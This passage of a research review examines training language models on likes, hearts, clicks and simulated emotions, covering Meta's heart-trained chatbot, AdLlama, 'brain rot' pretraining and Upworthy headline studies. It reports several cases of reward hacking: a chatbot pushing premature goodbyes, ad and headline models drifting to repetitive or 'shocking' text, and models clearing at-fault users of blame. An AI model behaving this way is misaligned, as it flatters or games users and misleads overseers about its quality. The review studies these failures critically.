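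*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is cited as evidence that the simulator is realistic. It found a correlation of 0.82 between the simulator's emotion scores and ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess relationships such as those between counsellors and clients. But DeepSeek-V3, which ran the simulator, also filled in the questionnaire, based on the thoughts it had written for the simulated users. The correlation therefore shows only that the simulator is consistent with itself.

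The choice of simulator also had a large effect. When Wang and colleagues trained the model with more reserved and demanding users, its score reached only 66.4, and the version that didn't write out its reasoning fell from 61.7 to 19.8. The models trained with the easier users also did better when tested on the harder users. The researchers suggest that demanding users gave the model too little feedback to learn from.

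What the simulated users want also matters. In RLVER's training set, 24.6% of them privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model in RLVER's environment and varied this share between 0% and 50%. They then showed the trained models 1,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged half of these people to be at fault.

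The proportion of at-fault authors whom the model cleared of blame rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, and didn't rise when there were none. The model could still distinguish the two groups as well as before, but it was more likely to side with everyone, including people who explicitly asked for honesty. The effect was somewhat smaller, but still clear, when the researchers replaced the emotion score with a general rating of the conversation. The mix of users therefore seems to matter more than whether the reward is based on emotion.

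Other projects instead reward a model for sounding empathetic. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes training in which a second model rates each reply for qualities such as warmth and whether it addresses the user's unspoken need. No user, real or simulated, reports a mood. In *Echo-N1*, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro infers what a person in a recorded conversation would want and grades possible replies. The annotator who originally labelled the conversation checks the results, because the team expected outside raters to judge replies by their own preferences instead of the user's. A reward model then learns from the graded replies.

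### Hearts from real users

Meta has tried something similar with real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the company's chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The team trained a reward model to predict the probability that a reply would get one, using a million replies, a tenth of which had. They then used this reward model, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

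To test the result, they randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, each of which answered at least a million prompts. A version that gave the heart reward a small weight received 9.7% more hearts than the version without it. One with triple that weight received 28% more, or about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a margin of error from just under 1% to almost 19%. That calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

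The training did make people press the heart button more often, but it is less clear whether they felt better. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, which suggests that they are related to emotion. People who gave more hearts on their first day were also somewhat more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. But the experiment didn't measure anyone's mood, and people often use a heart to end a conversation politely.

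The model learned from this habit. In the version with the strongest heart reward, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still typing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Their average scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% and 16%.

### From recognising a feeling to causing one

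A language model may be able to recognise emotion without being able to evoke it, just as a person can tell that a film is sad without being able to make one. Behavior-LLaVA learned to name the emotions in pictures, but it wasn't tested on producing anything that would move a viewer. Even when researchers generate emotional text, they may only check whether people recognise the emotion. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make its writing more emotional, and people rated the emotion they perceived in the text, which they could do without feeling it themselves.

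Better evidence would come from asking people how they feel throughout a conversation. *AttuneBench* (2026) is a step in this direction, with annotations that track people's moods in 200 real conversations with models. It evaluates models but doesn't test whether training on emotional reactions makes them better at changing moods. Whether changing someone's mood would also change their opinion is a separate question.

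There is a good argument that recognizing a reaction at least helps in evoking it, because a model that can predict the reaction can also guide the training of another model. For example, the average scores from Meta's reward model had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and training on those scores then produced more hearts.

But a model can accurately predict a reaction from something that doesn't cause it. In Meta's data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart, probably because people who had enjoyed a conversation gave one at the end. So "bye" helps predict hearts, but saying goodbye earlier might not make anyone happier. It's hard to tell from old records, because most of the goodbyes in them came when the user was ready to leave. To find out, developers would have to vary when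 the model says goodbye and see how people respond.

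## Pretraining on popular posts

Most of the models discussed so far had finished pretraining before researchers gave them any data on likes, hearts or moods. But popularity can also shape a model during pretraining, even if the data doesn't record likes, because a lot of pretraining text comes from places where people compete for an audience.

### Threads, filters and tags

A model trained on the plain text of discussion threads can learn from the replies which jokes get laughs. Popular text also gets copied, so the training data contains more copies of a viral joke than of a failed one unless developers remove the duplicates.

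*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) calculates that social media and other user-generated text makes up about 17% of The Pile, a large public collection of pretraining text. The figure is not an estimate for commercial models, whose makers often keep the mix of their training data secret.

Developers can also use popularity to filter training data. The best-known case is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. To find web pages that somebody had thought worth reading, OpenAI collected about eight million documents that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points. This filter probably did more to remove spam than to select viral writing, because three points is a low threshold and users were voting on the Reddit posts, not on the linked pages used to train the model.

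Or developers can keep everything and write a tag next to the text, as with behaviour tokens. Suppose a ferry company has 1,000 old posts, 100 of which got a lot of likes. Its developers put the word HIGH in front of those and LOW in front of the rest:

- HIGH: The captain's dog has learned to ring the bell.
- LOW: Rough weather this afternoon, so the 3:15 may run late.

The model trains in the usual way, except that its input includes the tag, so it learns p(text | tag), the probability of a text given its tag. To get a post that resembles the popular ones, the developers write the tag HIGH and let the model continue.

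In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried this with toxicity instead of popularity. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on 1.95 million documents from The Pile. A classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, and the researchers tagged each one "good" or "bad" based on its score. When asked for "good" text, the tagged model had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without tags. Tagging from the start also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with tags.

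The method might not work as well for likes. Toxicity depends mostly on the words, but likes also depend on the author, so a model asked for HIGH might just imitate celebrities.

### What a filter can't teach

Filtering and tagging lead a model to write in nearly the same way. A model trained only on the ferry company's 100 popular posts learns p(text | HIGH), and the tagged model uses the same probabilities when prompted with HIGH. The tagged model has the advantage of learning from all 1,000 posts. Korbak and colleagues found that tags gave the best trade-off between avoiding toxic text and keeping the model's general ability.

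The bigger difference is that a model trained only on popular posts can't learn how they differ from the rest. Suppose 60 of the 100 popular posts mention the weather and 20 mention the captain's dog, while 540 of the 900 other posts mention the weather and 20 mention the dog. A model trained on the popular posts alone would mention the weather three times as often as the dog. But the weather comes up in 60% of both groups, so it is unrelated to popularity, whereas half of all the posts that mention the dog were popular.

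The tagged model has the information to tell these apart. Bayes' rule turns its two text probabilities into a prediction about likes:

p(HIGH | text) / p(LOW | text) = [p(text | HIGH) / p(text | LOW)] × [p(HIGH) / p(LOW)]

If we look only at whether a post mentions the dog, the first ratio on the right is 20% divided by 2.2%, or 9, and the second is 100 divided by 900, or 1/9. Their product is 1, so a post that mentions the dog has even odds of being popular. For posts that mention the weather, the first ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 9, the same as for posts overall. Developers could use this calculation to pick the draft most likely to be popular.

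Making the same comparison with a filtered model would require a second model trained on unfiltered text. So filtering for popular posts produces a model that copies the habits and favourite subjects of popular people, but it may not distinguish the habits that attracted likes from the rest. Even the tagged model learns only what tends to accompany likes, which may not be what caused them.

### The "brain rot" experiment

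Xing and colleagues tested the effects of further pretraining a finished model on popular posts. They first published the work in October 2025 and have since added several checks. The title refers to "brain rot", slang for what too much trivial online content supposedly does to people.

From a million public Twitter posts, they built two training sets of about 1.2 million tokens each. One had posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 interactions, counting likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The other, the control, had posts of more than 100 tokens with 500 interactions or fewer. (The paper dates the posts to 2010. That is probably a mistake, because Twitter then had a limit of 140 characters and no quote tweets.)

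The team used four small open models: Llama 3 8B and three versions of Alibaba's Qwen. They trained each model for three passes over one of the sets or a mixture of the two. They then briefly trained it on instructions and answers, because further training on raw text tends to make a model worse at following instructions.

The table shows the scores for Llama 3 8B, out of 100. The reasoning test uses school science questions, which the model has to think through step by step. One of the long-context tasks is to list the most common words in a long text. For the risk scores, GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the model's answers to dangerous requests. The personality scores come from multiple-choice questions about how to act in various situations.

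| Test | Before | 0% popular posts | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 57.2 |
| Long context, overall | 93.9 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 71.0 |
| Long context, common words | 91.8 | 83.7 | 61.8 | 52.3 |
| Risk, HH-RLHF requests | 57.2 | 63.4 | 68.0 | 70.8 |
| Risk, AdvBench requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 29.4 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 24.0 | 47.0 |
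| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 31.0 | 33.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 68.0 | 64.3 |

The paper's abstract gives the model trained on 0% popular posts scores of 74.9 for reasoning and 84.4 for common words, but the detailed results give 72.1 and 83.7.

Reasoning and long-context scores fell as the share of short, popular posts grew. Much of the drop in reasoning scores came from the model skipping the reasoning. After training only on these posts, it gave no reasoning for 75% of the questions it got wrong, despite being told to think step by step. The gap between the two training sets was about 15 points on the version of the science test that asked for written reasoning, and under five points on a version that didn't.

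The damage was hard to undo. Even after ten times as much instruction training, the model's reasoning score was still 17 points below the original. The damage also depended on how much the training changed the model. With a learning rate one-tenth as large, which makes each update smaller, the long-context gap between the two sets shrank from about 19 points to four.

Reasoning scores fell less for the other models. For the Qwen models, the gap between the two training sets was four to seven points. On long-context tests, it ranged from less than one point for Qwen3 4B to 20 for the tiny Qwen2.5 0.5B. The researchers also trained the much larger Llama 3 70B on the short, popular posts, and its score on the science questions fell five points. But they compared it only with the original model, so we can't tell how much of that drop would have occurred with any further training.

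### Was it the popularity?

The two sets differ in length as well as popularity, and a model trained only on short posts might well learn to give short answers. Xing and colleagues therefore trained Llama 3 8B on posts chosen for only one of these qualities. They also tried a random sample of posts and a sample of ordinary web pages from C4, a standard collection.

| Llama 3 8B trained further on | Reasoning | Long context | AdvBench risk |
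|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Long posts | 75.2 | 90.1 | 61.2 |
| Short posts | 65.2 | 73.2 | 89.8 |
| Posts with no interactions | 70.7 | 83.9 | 64.8 |
| Popular posts | 54.1 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Popularity does seem to matter for reasoning. The model trained on popular posts scored almost 17 points below the one trained on posts with no interactions, while the gap between short and long posts was 10 points. Length mattered more for safety, where it made a difference of 29 points, compared with six for popularity.

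Training on web pages, the supposedly clean alternative, lowered the reasoning score by more than ten points, as much as training on random posts did. So about half of the 20-point drop from the original model could come from training this model on more raw text of almost any kind. On long-context tests, the web pages did little harm and random posts did a lot, which suggests that tweets in general are bad for that skill and popular ones are only somewhat worse.

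It's also unclear which feature of popular posts does the damage. They weren't matched with similar control posts, so they presumably come from more famous accounts and cover different subjects. Xing and colleagues ruled out some explanations. The short, popular posts had about as varied a vocabulary as the control posts and fewer near-duplicates (6% against 21%). The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini sort posts by quality, and found that quality had little to do with popularity. Training on the low-quality posts led to a lower reasoning score than training on the high-quality ones (67.7 against 76.6), but it did less harm than training on the short, popular posts.

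### Did the posts make the model nastier?

The psychopathy score is the most alarming result in the study, but probably the least reliable. Training Llama 3 8B on the control posts, which were long and mostly unremarkable, raised the score from 2.2 to about 40. The score was 29 when half the posts were popular and 74 when 80% were. It isn't a good measure of the effect of popularity, because it changed this much without any popular posts and didn't rise steadily as they were added.

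The other models did not show anything similar. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.3 after training on the control posts and 1.1 after training on the short, popular ones. Qwen3 4B scored 21.5 before any of this training and 2.1 after training on only short, popular posts. Llama's scores for openness and extraversion, which are supposedly good traits, also rose after training on either set of posts.

Training on popular posts could still plausibly affect a model's tone. Software that detects emotion gave the short, popular posts an average of 0.175 for negative sentiment, compared with 0.058 for the control posts, and 0.016 for anger, compared with 0.003. A model that learns to predict angrier text may become more likely to choose the hostile answer in a questionnaire. But the posts also differed in length, and the researchers present tone only as a possible explanation.

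None of the tests measured persuasion, and nobody read what the models wrote, so the study can't show whether training on popular posts made the models more engaging or convincing. A model that skips its reasoning would presumably be worse at making a careful argument, but it might be better at writing slogans. To find out, researchers could train one model on posts with popularity tags and another on the same posts without them, then have people read the output of both.

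### What companies say they train on

xAI, the maker of Grok (renamed SpacexAI in 2026), is the company most likely to have pretrained on engagement data, because it has close access to X. X tells users on its Grok help page that it may share their public posts with xAI for training and fine-tuning, along with metadata "such as engagement and reposts". This is the clearest public statement that likes could go into a large commercial model. It permits the companies to use the data, but X does not say there whether they have done so, or how.

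xAI's own documents are vaguer. In its privacy policy of December 2024, xAI (2024) said that it collected public X posts and engagement data, including views, likes, reposts and replies. A separate list of what it used to train models included "X Public Posts", which may or may not cover the engagement data. xAI (2025) later specified, in an addendum for Europe, that it trained on the public posts of users over 18. A later wording, which ConductAtlas' *Public X posts and engagement data used* (2026) recorded in July 2026, was that "the Service uses" these posts and counts. That could refer to training, or just to Grok looking up posts when it answers a question.

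The European Union requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated 8 July, mentions only "social media posts". An updated version published five weeks later, SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), names X as a source. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text but not the share that came from X. It refers to "associated metadata" in the material the company crawled but doesn't mention likes or other engagement counts.

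Both versions say that xAI doesn't train on posts from X users who have opted out. Switzerland's data protection authority, the FDPIC, looked into the use of public posts to train Grok and concluded that this opt-out, available since July 2024, was enough to comply with Swiss law.

In the United States, xAI has sued to stop California from enforcing a law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data (Simpson, 2026). The law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), xAI argues that its choice of datasets is a trade secret and that forcing it to reveal them amounts to taking its property without compensation. LawAI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't sue and have posted their summaries. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades developers on openness, gave xAI zero in its *xAI Transparency Report* both for disclosing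 its main public datasets and for describing its web crawling, though the European summary now at least names a crawler.

So when researchers measure how persuasive Grok-3 is, as some have, outsiders can't tell whether engagement data had anything to do with the result.

Meta has even more reactions to draw on. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had acknowledged using public Facebook posts to train AI. It isn't clear whether the training data included the like counts and "angry" reactions on those posts. The hearts that Meta used to train its chatbot were reactions to the chatbot's own replies, not to Facebook posts.

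Reddit sells access to its users' discussions. According to 404 Media, it reported data licensing contracts worth at least $203 million over two to three years in its stock market listing documents. CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025) puts the Google deal at $60 million a year and notes that OpenAI also has a deal. 9to5Mac quotes Reddit's announcement that Google would get access to "public posts, comments, etc." and more efficient ways to train models.

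Votes aren't on that list, unless the "etc." includes them. Reddit's data service normally supplies a score with each post and comment, so Google can probably see the scores, but it hasn't disclosed what it does with them. It could ignore them, use them to filter out unpopular comments, or add them to the training text as tags, and a model would learn quite different things in each case.

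## Writing text that gets more clicks and likes

Companies disclose little about engagement data in pretraining, but researchers have published several attempts to train a model directly to write more popular text. These attempts differ most in how the text was judged. Some researchers showed it to real people and recorded whether they clicked, while others scored it with a second model or a formula.

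### Rewriting unpopular tweets

PersuasionBench, a benchmark that Singh and colleagues built from matched company tweets, includes a writing test. The model receives the less popular tweet in a pair, along with the account and date, and has to write a better one. In some versions, it can also add or change an image, which it describes in words.

A good rewrite may look nothing like the real tweet that did better, so the researchers held a tournament. A judge model compared the rewrites with each other and with the two real tweets, and predicted which would get more likes. The researchers turned the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The chance that one competitor beats another depends only on the gap between their ratings:

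P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

The last column below applies this formula to each writer's chance of beating the original, unpopular tweet.

| Writer | Average Elo | Chance of beating the original |
|---|---|---|
| Company (the more popular real tweet) | 1357 | 90% |
| Vicuna 13B after training on likes | 1299 | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 1251 | 83% |
| GPT-4 | 1213 | 79% |
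| Llama 3 70B | 1187 | 77% |
| Company (the original tweet) | 979 | – |
| Vicuna 13B before training | 877 | 36% |

The trained model scores 48 points above GPT-4o, which gives it a 57% chance of winning a comparison. It scores 422 points above the untrained version, which gives it a 92% chance of winning. Before training, Vicuna usually made the tweets worse.

The paper calls these ratings averages, but 877 is lower than the untrained model's rating on any single task, so they can't be simple averages. Using simple averages of the task ratings lowers the two chances to about 55% and 88%, so the overall result changes little.

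The matched pairs mattered more for writing than for prediction. The version of Vicuna trained only on single tweets was nearly as good at picking the more popular tweet, but its rewrites were rated 1195, below GPT-4o's. The version also trained on pairs, without the extra written explanations, was rated 1293 and would beat the single-tweet version 64% of the time. Training a model to recognize popular tweets is apparently not quite enough, and it helps to include bad tweets paired with better ones. The skill was also fairly specific, since GPT-4o did better than the trained model at adapting a tweet for a different company's account (1241 against 1175).

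The judge is the weak point because it was trained on the same like data as the writer, plus the test tweets, so both can make the same mistakes. For example, both may associate likes with the language of big product launches, when some of those likes came from paid promotion. The writer would then make an ordinary tweet sound like a launch, and the judge would pick it, even without the paid promotion. The judge was usually right about pairs of real tweets, but it wasn't trained on tweets written by models. Nobody posted the rewrites to see how many likes they would get.

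### How Meta trained AdLlama

In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues at Meta describe testing AdLlama on real users. The model suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. A bookshop might type "Spend your weekend with a new book! Come visit the bookstore today." The model then offers several alternatives, which the shop can use, edit or ignore. An ad can run with up to five texts.

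Meta had launched this feature in November 2023 with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained to imitate ads that a larger model had rewritten using instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question". A later version also trained on examples from paid writers. Neither version learned from how ads had performed. AdLlama started from the later version and added click data in two stages.

Jiang and colleagues first trained a reward model. Facebook had long let advertisers enter several texts for one ad, so Meta had records of ads that had the same image, title and targeting settings but different main text. The researchers kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times. They formed about seven million pairs and labelled the text with the higher click rate (clicks divided by views) in each pair as the winner.

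The reward model gives each text y a score r(x, y), where x is the prompt. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, converts two scores into a probability that the first text wins:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

The first text's chance of winning depends only on its score minus the second text's score. It is 50% if the difference is 0 and 62% if the difference is 0.5. Elo ratings follow the same curve on a different scale, with a score difference of 1 equal to about 174 Elo points.

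Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded winners as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is

loss = −log P(winner beats loser)

When two texts' scores differ by 0.5, the penalty is 0.47 if the higher-scoring text won and 0.97 if it lost. The penalty is largest when the losing text scored much higher than the winner. The team also tried predicting each text's click rate directly, but that version was worse at ranking similar texts, which the writer depends on.

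The reward model was right only about 57% of the time on pairs it hadn't seen, but many of the labels must be close to random. A text with a 3% click rate and 2,000 views should get about 60 clicks, and luck alone would often make that 52 or 68. A text with a true click rate 6.7% higher should get 64. For pairs near the minimum number of views, luck can easily outweigh a real difference in the writing. Over seven million pairs the luck should mostly cancel out, so a model can learn something useful even though it often gets single pairs wrong.

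The second stage was reinforcement learning, which adjusted the language model to maximise the average value of

r(x, y) − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model) − α × length(y)

The first term is the reward, and the second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, so it is zero if the new model would write exactly as the old one did and grows as their choices diverge. The third term penalizes each token, because without it the model tended to write ads that were too long. The researchers chose β and α to set the strength of the two penalties.

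Even with these penalties, the reward kept rising after the writing had started to get worse. The model began to produce irrelevant or repetitive text that the reward model scored highly, a problem known as reward hacking or overoptimisation. Jiang and colleagues dealt with this by stopping training early. They monitored it with a second reward model, trained on different data, and had people compare a small number of outputs.

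### What the extra clicks show

For ten weeks from 16 February 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the later imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad texts. The researchers found that AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3% of views (p = 0.03), after adjusting for differences between advertisers, such as their earlier click rates.

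The standard error in the paper implies a 95% range of less than 1% to about 13% for the increase in click rate. Without the adjustments, the click rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a gain of 13%, but that comparison counts every view equally, so a few advertisers with huge audiences can strongly affect it. AdLlama probably increased clicks, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

It's also unclear how much of the increase came from better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more text variations (19.9 on average, up from 16.8) for about the same number of ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations also gave Facebook's delivery system more texts to choose from, and the system tends to show the ones that perform best.

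Suppose the click rates of an ad's texts typically vary by 10% around their average, and the system always finds the best one. The best of three texts should then be about 8.5% above average, and the best of four about 10.3% above. Adding a fourth text would therefore raise clicks by nearly 2% even if it were no better than the others. The actual increase in the number of texts was smaller than going from three to four, so under these assumptions it explains only a small part of the 6.7%, though it could explain more if the texts vary more.

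*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes a system that improves text through selection, without training the model. The model is prompted with the original text, the best version so far and a critique based on earlier results, and writes five new versions. In a simulation with 30 versions, showing them all equally often kept the open rate near the baseline. Thompson sampling, which shows a version more often as the evidence for it grows, eventually beat the best human-written version.

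The delivery system also complicates the training data. Two texts for the same ad have the same targeting settings, but Facebook decides who within the target group sees each one. If it shows a funny version to people who click on most ads, that version can get a higher click rate even if the humor had no effect. The researchers acknowledge that a click rate reflects both the users and the delivery system. They see this as an advantage because advertisers want to improve the click rate, but it makes it harder to tell whether the words influenced people.

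Clicks are themselves a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal, as Jiang and colleagues explain in a footnote. An ad that makes a product sound cheaper than it is could get more clicks but fewer sales. The experiment doesn't include sales, so we can't tell whether AdLlama's readers were more convinced or just more curious.

Finally, both groups had access to an AI model, so the test doesn't compare AdLlama with human writers. The result covers all the ads that advertisers created to get a response, including any they wrote without AI help. If many advertisers ignored the suggestions, the effect of the suggestions could be larger than 6.7%.

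### Learning from A/B tests

An A/B test avoids the delivery problem by showing people different versions at random. Many companies have archived years of these tests. Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra fine-tuned language models on A/B tests of email subject lines. According to *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025), by Erfan Loghmani, the models' subject lines got a higher click rate than human-written ones.

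Loghmani's own paper is about organisations that have engagement records but no experiments. A news site's headlines about a certain topic might have got more clicks in March, when the topic was in the news anyway. A model trained on these records could learn to keep writing about the topic long after interest has faded. Loghmani proposes a way to correct for such influences during fine-tuning, but running randomised experiments would be safer.

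Without reaction data, a general-purpose model can do worse than no model at all. ZenML, which keeps a database of AI deployments, describes how the neighbourhood network Nextdoor used ChatGPT to write subject lines for its notification emails. These got only 56% as many clicks as the old subject lines, which were just the first few words of a post and often as uninformative as "Hello!" Nextdoor then generated several candidates, scored them with a reward model and kept only those that scored well enough, a method called rejection sampling.

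Alibaba has trained a model on live feedback from the model's own ads, whereas AdLlama learned once from old human-written ads. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method. The model writes varied ads, using successful ones as examples. The researchers then measure the ads' click rates and train the model to prefer the ads that did better. Training gives more weight to pairs of ads when the difference in clicks is large and well established, which should help with the nearly random labels that limited Meta's reward model. Alibaba's team reports significantly higher click rates on a large shopping platform.

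Much of the public research uses headlines from Upworthy, a website that became famous for viral headlines in the early 2010s. Upworthy tested several headlines for most articles on randomly chosen readers and later released the results. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used these results to test Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on pairs of headlines for the same article. When asked which headline it would click on, the model picked the one with more clicks 53.7% of the time. After fine-tuning on clicks from earlier tests, it picked the one with more clicks 86.5% of the time.

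Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model from 2026, scored 72.1% without special training, while a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion parameters scored 83.2% after training on click data. So, at least for this audience, click data still helps small models predict clicks more accurately than the newest large models do without it. These scores aren't comparable with the 57% that Meta's reward model scored, because Jung and An used only pairs with a statistically clear winner.

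In one pair of headlines about Batman, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" got clicks from 1.20% of readers, and "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" got clicks from 0.27%. Qwen and Opus picked the second, while the fine-tuned Qwen picked the first. Headlines with question marks generally did worse in these tests, but Qwen without fine-tuning favoured them, and Opus underestimated how much they reduced clicks. A model asked for a headline that people will click on may therefore write one that sounds clickable but gets few clicks.

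The fine-tuned model's advantage depends on the behaviour it is predicting. On 200 new short videos, it was better than Claude Sonnet 5.5 at predicting which had a high ratio of likes to views. It had no clear lead in predicting news clicks when both models knew what the reader had clicked on before. Its predictions of how long people would watch a video were barely better than guessing. Jung and An suggest using their kind of model as a reward for training a model that writes, but they haven't tried it.

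### When every headline is shocking

Results from models trained to write headlines show why an accurate predictor may not be enough. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, Tong Wang, K. Sudhir and Hengguang Zhou trained a model on 23,437 headlines from A/B tests. These also came from Upworthy, according to ScienceBlog's *AI That Asks “Why” Writes Better Headlines*. With standard fine-tuning, the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%, and the headlines became more exaggerated and used a smaller vocabulary.

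This is the same kind of reward hacking that Meta saw, but here the training data came from randomised tests. Those tests can show that "shocking" attracted clicks when readers saw it occasionally, but nobody tested what would happen if almost half of all headlines used it. Readers would presumably get tired of the word, and the model can't learn this from old data.

To solve this, the researchers give the model explanations along with the results. They use another model to compare small batches of winning and losing headlines and generate possible reasons the winners won, such as leaving a gap in the story that makes readers curious. They keep the explanations that improve the writing across the whole training set, and include them when they fine-tune the headline-writing model. Human raters preferred the resulting headlines to those from standard fine-tuning by 38% to 31.5%. Singh and colleagues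 had also found that explanations helped their model predict reactions outside Twitter, so adding explanations may be a fairly general solution.

A simpler approach is to penalise clickbait directly. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) adjusts one setting to make a headline more engaging and another to steer it away from clickbait. It reports that headlines became more engaging while staying closer to the article, and concludes that optimising for engagement doesn't inevitably produce clickbait. However, it measures engagement as a quality of the text rather than by counting clicks. Wang, Sudhir and Zhou also tried a clickbait penalty, but it didn't improve all of their measures at once, whereas the explanations did.

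An early system, described in *Clickbait?* (2019), had a more basic problem with its reward. It used reinforcement learning to write sensational headlines. The reward model's examples of sensational writing were real headlines with a lot of comments, and its examples of dull writing came from a program that summarised articles, so it could do well just by telling human writing from machine writing. The researchers recognised that the reward was noisy and designed their training method to rely on it less.

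### When a formula replaces the audience

Testing text on real people is slow, expensive and sometimes unethical, so some researchers simulate the audience. Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2024), in *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models*, trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to spread messages through a simulated social network. Each user in the network has an opinion between 0 and 1, and a round of training goes like this:

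1. The model completes a sentence, such as "Cats are the most...".
2. A separate program rates how positive the text is, from 0 to 1.
3. One user posts the text. Each follower engages with it if its rating is within 0.2 of their own opinion.
4. The text then reaches the followers of everyone who engaged, and so on until nobody new joins in.
5. The reward is the square root of (number of engaged users × readability score).

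The model quickly learned to write positive text for networks with positive opinions. It took longer to learn to write negative text for negative networks, but usually came close to the maximum possible engagement there too. In negative and neutral networks, it beat GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B by a wide margin. But those models were only asked to finish the sentence and weren't told the audience or the goal, so their worse results aren't surprising.

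The only feature of a text that the simulation uses is its positivity rating. The team also ran it on a network of 7,589 real Twitter users from the Brexit debate. In that simulation, a real tweet calling democracy broken and urging people to vote Leave reached 2,700 users, and a bland paragraph by the model, which invited readers to "join us on this historical journey", reached 2,799. In a network from Italy's 2016 referendum, a real campaign slogan and the model's list of constitutional objections each reached 2,233 users. Real people would be unlikely to respond so similarly to such different messages.

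The researchers included the readability score to keep the text fluent, but it rewards the model for writing text that is harder to read. The score is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs and goes up with longer words and sentences.

The model learned to match a target number, which isn't evidence that it can write posts people will share. Matching a target could still be useful as one part of a larger system, and Coppolillo and colleagues designed the simulated audience so that others could replace it with a better one.

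The study of Brazilian climate comments used a measure a little closer to real reactions. For each generated comment, the researchers found the most similar real comment and used its number of likes as the estimated engagement score. Training on the most-liked comments instead of random ones raised this score from 2.20 to 7.25.

The estimate for the popular-comment model is less reliable than the other one. The likes come from the closest real comments, which were less similar to this model's comments (0.79 on average) than to the other model's (0.89). The score also varies with how many matches the researchers use, from 7.25 with the closest comment to 4.88 with the two closest and 7.96 with four. It was at least twice the other model's score in nearly every version, so the finding that the popular-comment model gets more engagement looks solid, but the figure of "three times more engagement"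 in *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* is too precise.

A third model, which wrote comments about what people intended to do, scored 2.26 on the same scale of estimated likes. The researchers describe this as similar to the 2.20 baseline. But the first two models wrote emotional comments, and each type of comment had its own set of real comments for comparison. If comments about intentions generally get fewer likes, 2.26 could be a good score. The paper gives no baseline for that type, so we can't tell whether training helped.

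### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the main results by how directly they reflect real people's reactions. It includes the Meta chatbot discussed earlier, which learned from heart emojis.

| Trained model | Who or what judged the text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AdLlama, by Jiang and colleagues | Facebook users, in a randomised test | Click rate up 6.7% over an imitation model |
| Meta's chatbot | Its users, in a randomised test | Up to 28% more hearts |
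| Alibaba's ad writer, in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* | Shoppers on a live platform | Significantly higher click rate |
| Email subject lines, described in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* | Email recipients | Higher click rate than human-written lines |
| Headlines with explanations, in *From What Works to Why It Works* | Human raters | Preferred to standard fine-tuning, 38% to 31.5% |
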